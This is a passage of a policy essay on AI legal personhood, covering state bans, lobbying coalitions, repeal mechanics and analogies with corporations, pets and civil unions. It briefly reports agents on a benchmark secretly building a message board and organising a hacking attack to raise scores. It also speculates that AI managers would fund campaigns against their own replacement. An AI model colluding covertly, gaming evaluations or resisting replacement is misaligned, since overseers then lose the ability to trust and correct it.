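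Many participants said they did not want to be the sort of person who would do such a thing. Someone could support a cruelty law for that reason without believing that AI has feelings. But the experiment is poor evidence that participants would pay higher prices so that a company could keep an old model running, because the sacrifice was only eight cents and they knew the experimenters could see their choices.

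### When a company profits from permanence

AI rights advocates would have a business ally in opposing deletion if a company could make money from keeping old models running. About 800,000 people may still have been using GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it. If 5% of them paid $30 a month, a specialist host would take in $14.4 million a year. The host would have a strong reason to lobby for a law forcing developers to license their retired models, and many of its heartbroken customers could testify in support.

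The large developers would fight the bill, so there would be businesses on both sides. The host's interests would also soon diverge from the advocates'. The host would want a licence to run the model rather than a model that owned itself, and it would expect to switch off the companion of anyone who stopped paying.

A developer might also support a duty of permanence because it would hurt its rivals more. Suppose one large companion company already guarantees to keep each model available for ten years. A statute requiring every company to do the same would cost that company nothing extra, while a start-up might be unable to raise the money to comply. This resembles the case of the eastern coal mines. Advocates would have reason to read the definitions carefully, since the company would presumably prefer a duty that expired when a customer cancelled.

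### When AI entities have money

AI entities might themselves become political donors. If 10,000 of them each spent $500 on a campaign, it would have $5 million, more than six times what Eleos took in during 2024. It is uncertain whether they could do this lawfully, but a campaign on that scale would not need much support from existing advocates.

What the entities campaign for will depend on who controls their money. If human owners do, the entities will probably seek lower fees and wider commercial powers, as other companies do. An AI manager that could spend freely might care more about avoiding replacement. If so, it would spend the money campaigning for the legal rights that developers oppose.

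AI systems may also avoid Olson's problem of members leaving the work to one another. If 10,000 entities run copies of the same model and receive similar instructions, each may expect the others to reason as it does, so none can count on the others to pay while it keeps its $500. This is speculative, but large numbers of agents have already coordinated without being asked. Suleyman describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on a benchmark. They built a hidden message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and organised a hacking attack to improve their scores, but they showed no interest in their legal status.

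### When AI systems argue for themselves

Many experts expect some conscious AI systems to claim legal protection, and existing chatbots can already make the case if someone trains or asks them to. UFAIR features the words of a chatbot, Maya, prominently in its campaign, and Maya has written all or part of some of its blog posts. But UFAIR's AIs ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI controlled and has since retired. A company that can retrain or retire a chatbot has a large advantage over advocates who rely on what it says.

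It is less clear whether such testimony would persuade anyone. In Caviola's experiment with the harm button, the AI's claims to be conscious only very slightly raised people's estimates of its capacity to suffer.

Another study, which Caviola ran with Ali Ladak, asked more than 1,000 Americans to imagine a colleague in the year 2100 called Emma, who seems human on a video call but turns out to be an AI. Participants rated the extent to which she and other beings had real feelings, on a scale from 0 to 100. A human scored close to 100, an ant about 45 and ChatGPT about 10. Emma scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT. Her rating rose when the researchers added that all experts agreed she was conscious, and a little more when they added a year of close friendship, but it stayed below the ant's. Even an exact copy of a human brain in a lifelike robot body scored only as high as the ant.

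These were averages of widely differing answers, and people are bad at predicting how they would feel about a technology they have never encountered. Still, the results are discouraging for advocates, because expert agreement is one of the few things a research body could hope to offer. They also suggest that a long friendship with an AI would turn some people into allies and leave others unmoved, which would probably lead to bitter arguments.

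Developers will train their systems differently depending on what they sell. A company that sells companions may earn more if they seem to have feelings, while one that sells accounting software has no reason to want that. A law that required all models to deny being conscious would therefore hurt the first company and suit the second. Caviola also warns of a shallow ethical consumerism, in which customers want happy AIs and companies respond by making them look happy. That might satisfy attached users but not serious advocates, who would lose many potential supporters because the AIs seemed happy.

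### What happened with animals

Caviola and the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Jonathan Birch have used the treatment of animals as a guide to how society may respond to AI that could be conscious. The comparison is useful because nearly everyone now accepts that pigs can suffer, yet this has done very little to protect them. Moral concern tends to be set aside when it threatens an industry or a habit that people enjoy.

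Economic interest can also affect what people believe. In 2012 the psychologist Brock Bastian and colleagues found that people credited cows and sheep with less of a mind when they expected to eat beef or lamb soon afterwards. If the same thing happens with AI, a firm that relies on a million unpaid software agents, and the customers who benefit from its low prices, will find it easy to believe that the agents feel nothing, whether or not that is true.

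Americans spend about $150 billion a year on pets, so a large industry gains when people think of a dog as one of the family. But this concern for animals doesn't extend far beyond pets. Someone who pays thousands of dollars for a dog's operation may still feed it pork, and the federal Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals raised for food.

People may come to treat AI companions like pets, and the agents that write code or answer customer complaints like farm animals. Attached users would then campaign for a law that protected companions and ignored other AI systems. An advocate who thinks any AI system might suffer would care far more about those other systems, because there could be so many of them. The advocate would have to decide whether a companion law was a useful first step or would let everyone else feel they had dealt with the problem.

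Industry and animal advocates have occasionally supported the same bill. In 2011 the United Egg Producers, a trade group, and the Humane Society of the United States agreed to seek a federal law that would give caged hens roughly twice as much space. The producers wanted one national standard in place of conflicting state laws, and the Humane Society wanted better conditions for hundreds of millions of birds. Some other animal groups opposed the bill because it would have set a federal standard that allowed cages.

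Congress never passed the hen bill. Beef and pork producers lobbied against it, although it did not apply to them, because they feared a federal rule for hens would lead to one for cattle and pigs. The makers of coding agents might oppose a law to protect AI companions for a similar reason.

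## Who would oppose wider status, and could they get it repealed?

Opponents of AI personhood in the United States are already trying to rule it out before anyone grants it. Alexander and Caviola count bills to do this in 12 states since 2022. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Such a ban is fairly easy to pass because nobody yet owns, works for or has lent money to an AI person. Repealing a status that people already use would be much harder, and the outcome would depend on factors such as how many AI entities existed and whom they owed money to.

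### The bans so far

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) bars AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" from receiving personhood. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, was mainly trying to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for nature, according to East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank, treated the bill as a defence of people's right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology.

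North Dakota's ban began in much the same way. Its sponsor, Cole Christensen, had been reading about rivers that had become legal persons. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) show that the House committee heard the bill for ten minutes and approved it the next day in a three-minute meeting. The North Dakota Family Alliance, a conservative Christian group, spoke in favour, and five residents wrote in support, two of them in almost identical words. The state's Catholic Conference opposed the bill at the Senate hearing, the Chamber of Commerce was neutral there, and no AI company appears in the record.

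One of the five residents, an engineer named Richard Jensen, raised the judgment-proof problem. He pointed out that anyone can copy an AI as easily as a file, and that its builder might escape all consequences if there was no "person and bank account to sue". The Senate then replaced the separate ban with a change to the state's general definition of "person", which took effect on 12 April 2023, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023).

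The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any government body in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI or in ten other categories, including plants, weather and astronomical objects. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that the Senate split along party lines and that a national environmental group asked the governor to veto the bill. The governor signed it on 20 March, according to FastDemocracy's *H.B. 249 Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024).

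Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of 11 categories, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The figure of 12 states overstates how many legislatures have thought about AI, since some borrowed a text largely about rivers and animals.

Tennessee's ban, enacted in April 2026, is the first of the four to deal only with machines. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors mention chatbots running for office, companies appointing AI chief executives, and suicides among people attached to AI companions. One sponsor, Senator Mark Pody, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life". The ban would not have prevented the suicides, because the chatbots involved were not legal persons.

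| State | Status of the bill | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Signed March 2022 | 50–17 | 30–5 |
| North Dakota | In force from April 2023 | 12–1 in committee | 6–0 in committee |
| Utah | Signed March 2024 | 58–11 | 19–6 |
| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | 93–2 | 26–6 |
| Oklahoma | Died in the Senate, 2026 | 94–2 | Did not pass |
| Ohio | In a House committee, April 2026 | None yet | None yet |

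The Tennessee votes come from FastDemocracy, and Ohio's status from the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.

### What the bans would block

All four bans are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature could repeal them by majority vote. Alexander and Caviola think the bans mainly affect judges, who might otherwise recognise an AI system as a person without a statute. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has sued to overturn Utah's ban, arguing that a legislature cannot dictate legal conclusions to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026.

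The bans may do little to stop AI systems from running companies. An A-corp would be a company with human owners, and all four states still treat companies as legal persons. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would go much further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity. Any attempt to hold an AI system liable would be void, and responsibility would fall on its owner or user, or on the developer if the design was defective. Victims could also pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded its AI subsidiary. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, the proposed AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, would likewise declare AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from personhood and marriage.

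Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, questioned the sponsors of the Idaho and Utah bans and concluded that the sponsors define a person by human genetics. Kalantry objects that this definition cannot explain why both states recognise companies. A sponsor could answer that a company is a way for human beings to act together. That is a reasonable description of an ordinary business such as a bakery, but it fits Bayern's paired companies poorly because they have no human members. Kalantry also opposes AI personhood, partly because an AI defendant might be judgment-proof.

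Alexander and Caviola accept that AI systems might use property rights to accumulate power, but think a legislature should ban the dangerous rights, such as voting, and leave the rest open. Like Arbel and colleagues, they think an agent with assets to lose might be easier to control. Nobody has tested this at scale, so it is a better argument for small trials than for a general status, and a fair argument against a ban that would prevent those trials.

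### Who is in the opposing coalition?

The hearings on Ohio's bill to ban AI personhood show that two kinds of opponent can support the same bill for different reasons. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, believes that only human beings bear the image of God and that AI will never be sentient. He also wants to stop defendants from avoiding liability by blaming a machine. Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because it would close a liability loophole.

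TechNet, whose members include leading AI firms, was the only opponent of the bill on the witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*. It objected that the bill's definition of AI could cover almost any software and that the liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. Route Fifty reports no complaint from TechNet about the bill's ban on AI personhood. Falcon Forge AI, a small AI company, testified in favour. Nobody appeared on behalf of users of AI companions, although the bill would void any marriage to a chatbot.

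A broader coalition formed around the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). One of its 33 principles is that AI must not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design AI systems that would deserve it. Another is that companies must not use AI as a liability shield. The declaration's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Parents RISE! and the consumer group Public Citizen, according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026). Individual supporters range from Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, to Susan Rice, former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

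Signing a declaration takes very little effort, and signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. A teachers' union may have signed because of the principles on children and may never send anyone to a hearing on company law. The institute has more at stake and has begun an advertising campaign on AI that could cost up to $8 million.

Some of these groups have already put more effort into fights over AI. Unions and child-safety groups backed California's bill against blaming harm on an autonomous AI. In early 2026, about 15,000 New York nurses went on strike, partly over AI, and won safeguards in their contracts, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). But the nurses were defending their own working conditions. How hard a union would fight an AI-entity statute probably depends on whether AI-run employers start to compete with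 its members' employers or injure its members.

California's consumer attorneys supported the same bill, and lawyers for injured people would probably also oppose an entity that reduced their fees. Insurers are harder to predict because they might welcome compulsory cover and then oppose it after a few very large claims.

Developers could also divide this coalition. If opponents proposed a bill that abolished AI entities and made developers pay for all the harm their systems cause, developers could offer to accept abolition if legislators dropped the liability rule. Religious opponents of machine personhood would get most of what they wanted, but injured people would lose the ability to sue the AI entity without gaining a new claim against developers. North Dakota's business lobby stayed neutral on a ban without liability rules, while Ohio's technology lobby fought a ban that included them.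 Two bills are thin evidence, but they suggest that business cares much more about liability than about personhood.

### Why an unpopular technology can keep a favourable law

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 63% of adults held this view and 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said the same in a YouGov poll (2026).

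In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The institute is a campaign group, and few people would say they were against human oversight, so the poll is little evidence of how many would oppose a company with an AI manager, full insurance and a human owner.

Rival political groups spent money to influence AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Donors to Leading the Future, the industry's network, included Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm is the parent of a16z crypto, which helped to shape Wyoming's DUNA law. Its rival, Public First Action, backed candidates from both parties who favoured regulation. Transformer's post-election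 analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

These results might make legislators less afraid of the industry, but they would be little help in deciding what to do about an AI-entity statute. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their electricity bills or their children, and a legislature can respond to those worries without changing company law. In 2026, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed laws restricting how chatbots interact with people, especially children, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026). Legislators who voted for those laws can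 already cite them to anxious voters.

Oklahoma's proposed ban on AI personhood failed even though the state House passed it by 94 votes to 2, which shows how little popularity can matter. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" and that companies should not be able to blame it for accidents, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he also presents the bill as a way to keep rights with people.

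The bill then died in the Senate. Maynard said "a lot of bills got caught up" there that year. President Trump's order discouraging state regulation of AI may have made senators cautious, though Maynard did not think it covered the bill. He hopes to revive some of the ideas but can run only eight bills a year. If a ban that harmed almost nobody could run out of time after a 94–2 vote, so could a repeal, which people would also lobby against.

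Obscurity can help opponents too. Wyoming ended purely algorithmic management less than a year after allowing it, when probably hardly anyone depended on it.

### What would make repeal more likely?

If only 40 AI entities had legal status, a legislature could find out what each one owned and owed, and pay a few officials to close them. If there were 40,000, it would hear objections from landlords, suppliers and employees in every district. The owners might also fight hard, even if the status had never made them richer, because the price they paid for their entities already included the value of the status, and repeal would wipe out that value. Economists call this the transitional gains trap. Repeal is therefore easiest early, before many people have organised their businesses around the status, but that is also when the status has had the least time to do visible harm.

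Creditors of AI entities could be on either side of a repeal fight. A bank with a mortgage on an AI entity's warehouse can take the warehouse if the entity closes, so it may not care much about repeal. A supplier owed $80,000 with no security would care a great deal. If a few large lenders held most of the unsecured debt, they would probably hire a lobbyist, but 50,000 customers with $30 each in unused credit would not. Creditors might support a repeal that made the owners or the developer responsible for the debts.

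A scandal gives opponents identifiable victims who can testify. It doesn't have to involve an AI entity, since the sponsors of Tennessee's ban cited deaths linked to ordinary chatbots in arguing for it. But the owners of AI entities would probably offer a narrower remedy, such as higher compulsory insurance, and a legislator who wants to act before the session ends may accept it.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, could matter more than any of this. Suppose 46 members of a 100-member chamber want to keep AI entities, 44 want to abolish them, and ten will not vote for a bill either way. A bill needs 51 votes to pass. If the law is permanent, the repeal bill gets 44 votes and the entities keep their status. If members hold the same opinions but the law is about to expire, the renewal bill gets 46 votes and the entities lose their status.

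A sunset clause would also affect who came to depend on the law. A bank would hesitate to make a 20-year loan to an entity that might lose its legal existence in ten years. With fewer long loans and leases, fewer people would have a reason to demand renewal. If an industry grew up anyway, renewal could become routine, as it did for years with parts of the PATRIOT Act, the American surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks.

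None of the bans on AI personhood has a sunset clause. The Regulatory Review recommends that legislatures let them expire after ten years unless renewed, or review them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science of AI minds has materially changed. Without such a clause, legislative inertia protects a ban as much as it protects a permanent grant of status. In the invented chamber, a ban would survive even if 46 members wanted to lift it and 44 wanted to keep it.

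### Repealing an invented AI-entity act

Suppose a state passes an act in 2028 allowing AI-run entities whose human owners can lose only what they invested. By 2033 there are 4,000 of these entities. One causes a fatal explosion and can pay only a fraction of the damages, and the next legislature decides to repeal the act.

Another of the 4,000 runs cold stores for fruit growers. Its buildings and equipment would normally sell for $3.5 million. It owes $2 million to a bank, which has a mortgage on the buildings, and $1 million to growers. A family next door has also won $4 million in court after an ammonia leak.

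The simplest repeal would be one sentence declaring that AI entities are no longer legal persons, but that would leave it unclear who owned the cold stores and who owed the money. Copying the language of Ohio's bill could make things worse, because that bill attributes an AI system's assets to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and voids attempts to hold the AI liable. Those clauses make sense in a state that has never had AI entities, but in a repeal they might give the owner a claim to the $3.5 million and an argument for not paying the debts.

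Judges would probably look for a way to let creditors follow the assets. The US Constitution also bars states from passing laws that impair contracts. That would help the bank and the growers, but it might help the family less, because its claim arises from an injury, not a contract. All sides would spend money on lawyers that could have gone towards the debts.

A more careful repeal would give the entities time to wind up. Delaware, for example, keeps a dissolved corporation in existence for at least three years so it can settle its affairs and defend lawsuits. The cold-store entity would stop taking new business, and a human liquidator would sell its property and pay the bank first. The growers and the family would share the rest in proportion to what they were owed.

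The price would depend on how many other entities were selling at once. If the repeal forced all 4,000 to sell within a few months, the cold stores might sell for only $2.5 million.

| Creditor | Amount owed | Paid after a normal sale | Paid after a rushed sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Growers | $1 million | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Injured family | $4 million | $1.2 million | $400,000 |

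The rushed sale would cost the injured family $800,000, even though legislators passed the repeal because they were angry about uncompensated victims. A longer deadline would allow a better price, but it would also give entities time to move. Those with plenty of money could register in another state and take their assets with them, leaving behind those that could not pay. To prevent this, the legislature would have to forbid an entity to leave until it had paid its debts or its creditors had agreed.

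Alternatively, the legislature could let each entity become an ordinary company with human directors and keep its property and debts. Nobody would have to sell a cold store, and the family would still have a claim against a business that was earning money, so they might eventually receive more than they would from a sale. Conversion would probably provoke the least resistance, and it would satisfy people who mainly objected to a machine being in charge.

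It would not satisfy people whose main objection was to limited liability, because the owners of an ordinary company have that too. To address their objection, the legislature could make owners or developers pay for any future harm that the business could not cover, and it could do this without abolishing AI entities. If limited liability had been the main attraction, few people would then form new ones, even if the act remained law.

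Repeal would be much harder if the act had also recognised the AI manager as a natural person. Turning the entity into an ordinary company would settle who owned the cold stores, but not whether the state could take away the manager's own rights. The Constitution forbids states to deprive any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the courts might not let a legislature avoid that rule by declaring that someone was no longer a person.

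## What happened when earlier limited legal statuses met organised interests?

No legislature has yet had to repeal an AI-entity act, so the nearest evidence comes from other cases where a limited legal status was granted or considered. American companies turned a few commercial powers into most of the constitutional rights that people have. Pet owners won new legal protections for their animals, except where vets would have had to pay. Campaigners who sought legal rights for an elephant in New York and a lake in Ohio lost. Many countries that began with civil unions for same-sex couples later allowed them to marry, but several have not. The European Union considered a legal status for robots but dropped the idea before any robot had received it.

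### Companies and the courts

*We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) traces companies' constitutional rights to a Supreme Court case of 1809. Georgia had taxed the Bank of the United States, a private company chartered by Congress. The Bank refused to pay, hoping the Supreme Court would rule on the tax, and a tax collector seized two boxes of silver from its Savannah branch. The Bank wanted to sue in federal court because Georgia's judges would probably side with the state. The Constitution opened federal courts to disputes between "citizens" of different states, and Chief Justice John Marshall let companies use them, reasoning that their members were citizens.

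The Supreme Court did not hear a case explicitly about the constitutional rights of African Americans until 1857, or of women until 1873, and it ruled against them both times.

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 to protect freed slaves, gave companies much more scope to claim rights. It promises due process and equal protection to any "person". In 1882 Roscoe Conkling, a railroad's lawyer who had sat on the committee that wrote the amendment, told the Supreme Court that the committee had chosen the word to include companies. This was untrue, but the Court soon accepted his conclusion. By 1912 it had decided 312 cases about companies' rights under the amendment and 28 about those of African Americans. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement* puts the total number of Fourteenth Amendment cases at 604, so companies accounted for 52% and African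 Americans for less than 5%. It adds that companies won most of their cases.

The number of cases better reflects who could afford to reach the Court than how many rights they gained. A suit that costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of ending a $500,000 yearly tax is worth bringing if the tax would otherwise last more than two years. Winkler (2018), in *The Long History of Corporate Rights*, calls such suits a business expense that might pay off handsomely. Even a failed suit may make lawmakers more hesitant about the next regulation.

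Companies gained these rights without persuading the public. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that companies could spend money to influence elections, and polls found large majorities of both parties opposed. In 2014 the Court expanded companies' rights again, letting a chain of craft shops refuse on religious grounds to cover birth control in its health plan. By 2016 sixteen states and hundreds of municipalities had endorsed a constitutional amendment to reverse *Citizens United*, but an amendment needs 38 states, and none has passed. A right granted by a constitutional court is therefore much harder to withdraw than one granted by a companies act.

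Winkler finds that personhood has more often limited companies' rights than expanded them, although critics of *Citizens United* often blame the idea that companies are people. The Supreme Court usually extended companies' rights by treating a company as an association that could claim the rights of its members, and tended to grant fewer rights when it treated the company as a separate person. In 1839, for example, it held that a company could not claim its members' privileges as citizens of a state.

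If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, they could base the constitutional rights of an A-corp, the proposed company with human owners and an AI manager, on the rights of its owners. Bayern's paired companies own each other, so they have no human members whose rights a court could extend to them. The companies furthest from human control would therefore have the weakest constitutional claims.

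Companies also gained from the victories of more sympathetic organisations. In the early twentieth century the US Supreme Court gave companies property rights but not liberties such as free speech. It later extended liberties to newspapers and to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group that was legally a corporation. It rarely distinguished between kinds of corporation, so oil and tobacco companies benefited too. A developer seeking a new right for AI entities might likewise seek it first for one that does sympathetic work, such as running a children's hospice.

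Companies got their commercial powers mainly from legislatures, which sometimes reduced them. In Britain, the Bubble Act of 1720 made it very difficult to form a company with tradable shares for about a century. Parliament passed the act in June, before the collapse in the South Sea Company's share price that Winkler blames for it. Some historians think the company wanted the act, to stop rivals from competing for investors' money. If they are right, a company that already held a legal privilege helped to deny it to newcomers.

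New Jersey had attracted many of America's largest companies with a permissive law. In 1913, Governor Woodrow Wilson signed seven acts to restrain monopolies, and companies moved to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the acts within a few years but never won the business back.

### Pets, and who pays for affection

Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble, when she died in 2007. A judge later cut it to $2 million. Gifts like this used to be legally doubtful, because a trust normally needs a beneficiary who can go to court to enforce it. States solved this by letting a person enforce the trust for the animal, and since 2016 all fifty have had a pet trust law. The animal still owns nothing, but the trustee has a legal duty to spend the money on its care.

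Divorce law has moved in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2025, eight states and Washington, D.C., passed laws directing courts to consider a pet's well-being or best interest when a couple separates, according to the American Bar Association's Animal Law Committee (2026).

Laws on pet trusts and on pets in divorce place little burden on outsiders. The owner funds the trust, and a divorce judge has to decide who gets the pet anyway. Owners have had far less success seeking money from people who accidentally kill their pets.

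The leading case is the Texas Supreme Court's *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013). In 2009 the Medlen family's dog, Avery, escaped and ended up in a Fort Worth shelter. Staff tagged his cage to hold him for his owners, but a worker mistakenly put him on the euthanasia list and he was killed. Avery had little or no market value, so the family sued for his sentimental value.

Texas already allowed damages for the sentimental value of heirlooms, such as an old wedding veil, and a lower court reasoned that a dog was property too. The Texas Supreme Court disagreed and held that owners cannot recover a dog's sentimental value. It relied on an 1891 decision about three poisoned Newfoundlands, which had valued a dog by its market price or its usefulness. It also thought that the Medlens had lost companionship, which Texas law compensates only for a few close human relationships.

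The court cited supporting decisions from 28 other states and three opposing decisions. All three opposing decisions came from states that also had rulings supporting the court's position.

The court was also reassured that most of the outside briefs from pet-welfare organisations agreed with it. One came from the American Kennel Club and what the court called "several other pet-welfare groups". The American Kennel Club's *Texas Supreme Court Reverses Lower Court* lists these groups, which include the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), the American Pet Products Association and the Pet Industry Joint Advisory Council. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Shook Public Policy Group Spearheads Victory in Texas Supreme Court*, one of the law firm's partners wrote the brief for the Animal Health Institute, which represents makers of animal medicines. The brief warned that pet litigation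 would become a "cottage industry" and expose vets, shelters and even dog sitters to claims. In Yandle's terms, the bootleggers, who had a financial interest in the ruling, were allied with some Baptists, who had a moral one.

The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) has kept up this campaign for years. In 2007 it sought federal laws on damages for emotional loss and on keeping animals' legal status as property (AVMA, 2007). Its standing policy, *Recovery of monetary damages in litigation involving animals*, accepts that an owner may sometimes recover more than a pet's market price, for example to cover vets' bills, but only for economic losses.

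AVMA's *Letter of Opposition* (2025) argues against a Rhode Island bill that would have let pet owners claim for lost companionship. It says that insurance would cost more, vets would turn away risky cases, and more owners would put animals down because they could not afford treatment. It also notes that Rhode Island had only 270 employed vets to share the cost. One extra award of $50,000 a year would cost each of them about $185, and ten would cost each about $1,850. However, insurers can spread the risk over other states, which weakens the argument about the small number of local vets.

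The letter's comparison with human relationships is stronger. Rhode Island gives no such damages for the death of a best friend or a fiancé, but the bill would have allowed them for the death of a dog. Judges may have rejected these claims for that reason alone, regardless of what vets said.

Still, the vets' opposition illustrates Olson's argument about small groups well. About 62% of American households own a pet, but few expect to sue a vet, while every vet buys insurance. Rhode Island also has one of the new pet custody laws, so its legislators were evidently willing to treat pets as more than ordinary property when no profession had to pay for it.

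Exempting the best-organised opponents from a bill may not end their opposition either. Cushing, a columnist in the trade magazine *Today's Veterinary Business*, urged readers to fight one bill even after its sponsors had exempted vets, because trainers, groomers, dog walkers and drug makers would remain at risk. In Brooklyn, a judge recently allowed a family to seek the kind of compensation normally reserved for people who see a relative hurt or killed. New York's veterinary society, NYSVMS, warns that the ruling erodes the idea that pets are property and could soon lead to claims against vets.

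### An elephant, a lake and a river

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which relies on donations, asked New York's courts to treat an elephant called Happy as a person solely for habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner challenges detention. The group wanted her moved to a sanctuary from the Bronx Zoo, where she had spent decades. In 2005 Happy had recognised herself in a mirror, which few species can do. More than a million people signed a petition for her release.

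In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to grant habeas corpus to an elephant named Happy. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve care, but held that habeas corpus protects only human beings. It worried about how a ruling for Happy would affect pet owners, farms and medical research, and said the legislature should decide on such a change. Groups representing zoos, farmers and researchers had urged the court to rule this way. In January 2025 Colorado's supreme court rejected a similar claim for five elephants.

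The case concerned only one elephant, at a zoo that had already decided to stop acquiring new ones, so letting her go would have left almost nobody worse off. The dairy farmers' fear was a slippery slope argument about what the next case might mean for farms.

Toledo, Ohio, gave legal rights to Lake Erie. In 2014 a toxic algae bloom in the lake had left several hundred thousand people without safe tap water for about three days. Residents organised a vote, and in February 2019 the Lake Erie Bill of Rights passed with 61% of the vote, on a turnout of only about 9%. It gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", and any resident could sue a farm or factory anywhere in the watershed on the lake's behalf.

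The oil company BP gave about $300,000 to the campaign against the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which voters in Toledo, Ohio, passed in February 2019 to give the lake legal rights. A farm sued the day after the vote, and the state of Ohio joined the suit. That July, at the urging of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, legislators added a clause to the state budget barring anyone from suing on behalf of nature. A federal judge struck down the whole measure in February 2020 because it was too vague for farmers to know how much fertiliser was too much. By then several states were considering laws against similar measures, and some of them, including Idaho and Utah, later barred personhood for AI as well.

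New Zealand's Whanganui River did much better. In 2017 Parliament made it a legal person, with one guardian appointed by the government and one by the river's Māori tribes. The tribes had been pressing their claims since the nineteenth century under a treaty with the Crown, and the law was part of a settlement that included NZ$80 million in compensation and a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health. A national park received a similar status in 2014 and a mountain in 2025.

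The tribes were at least as attached to the river as anyone was to Lake Erie, but they also had a legal claim that the government wanted to settle. The law did not change existing private property rights or water permits, so farmers along the river had little reason to oppose it. Toledo's measure, by contrast, threatened farmers and factories with lawsuits from the day it passed.

### Did civil unions lead to marriage?

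Denmark created the first civil unions for same-sex couples in 1989, giving them most of the rights of marriage without the name. By the end of the 1990s some scholars had concluded that countries reached same-sex marriage by fixed steps. On this account, countries first decriminalised gay sex, then banned discrimination, then recognised partnerships, and each step made the next easier. Kees Waaldijk, the Dutch lawyer who proposed this, thought that partnerships in the Netherlands had helped the move towards same-sex marriage because they drew attention to the one thing couples still lacked.

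In *Incrementalism Revisited*, Hamilton and Sperti (2023) compared this theory with what happened in Italy and parts of the United Kingdom. England and Wales followed it closely, but Italy has had civil unions since 2016 and still does not allow same-sex marriage. Hamilton and Sperti conclude that the theory is a useful starting point but cannot be used to predict whether or when Italy will allow it.

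Italy's delay is not yet unusual. These are the years in which some European countries passed or introduced each status:

| Country | Partnership or civil union | Marriage | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Germany | 2001 | 2017 | 16 |
| France | 1999 | 2013 | 14 |
| England and Wales | 2004 | 2013 | 9 |
| Greece | 2015 | 2024 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2001 | 3 |
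| Italy | 2016 | None | 10 so far |

Germany eventually moved from partnerships to marriage, though it still had not done so after ten years. Some other countries may be stuck at civil unions. Besides Italy, European Newsroom's *Slovakia curb on same-sex rights sparks concern over LGBTIQ rights* names Hungary, Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, the Czech Republic and Monaco as having civil unions without marriage. The Czech parliament cut a bill for full marriage down to partnerships, which took effect in January 2025, according to ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Czechia* (2026).

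In 2013, Croatian voters put a clause in the constitution defining marriage as the union of a woman and a man. The following year, parliament gave same-sex couples a partnership with nearly all the rights of marriage. Volokh argued that a firm constitutional limit can make people more willing to accept a modest reform. Croatia looks like an example, although the government might have passed the partnership law anyway.

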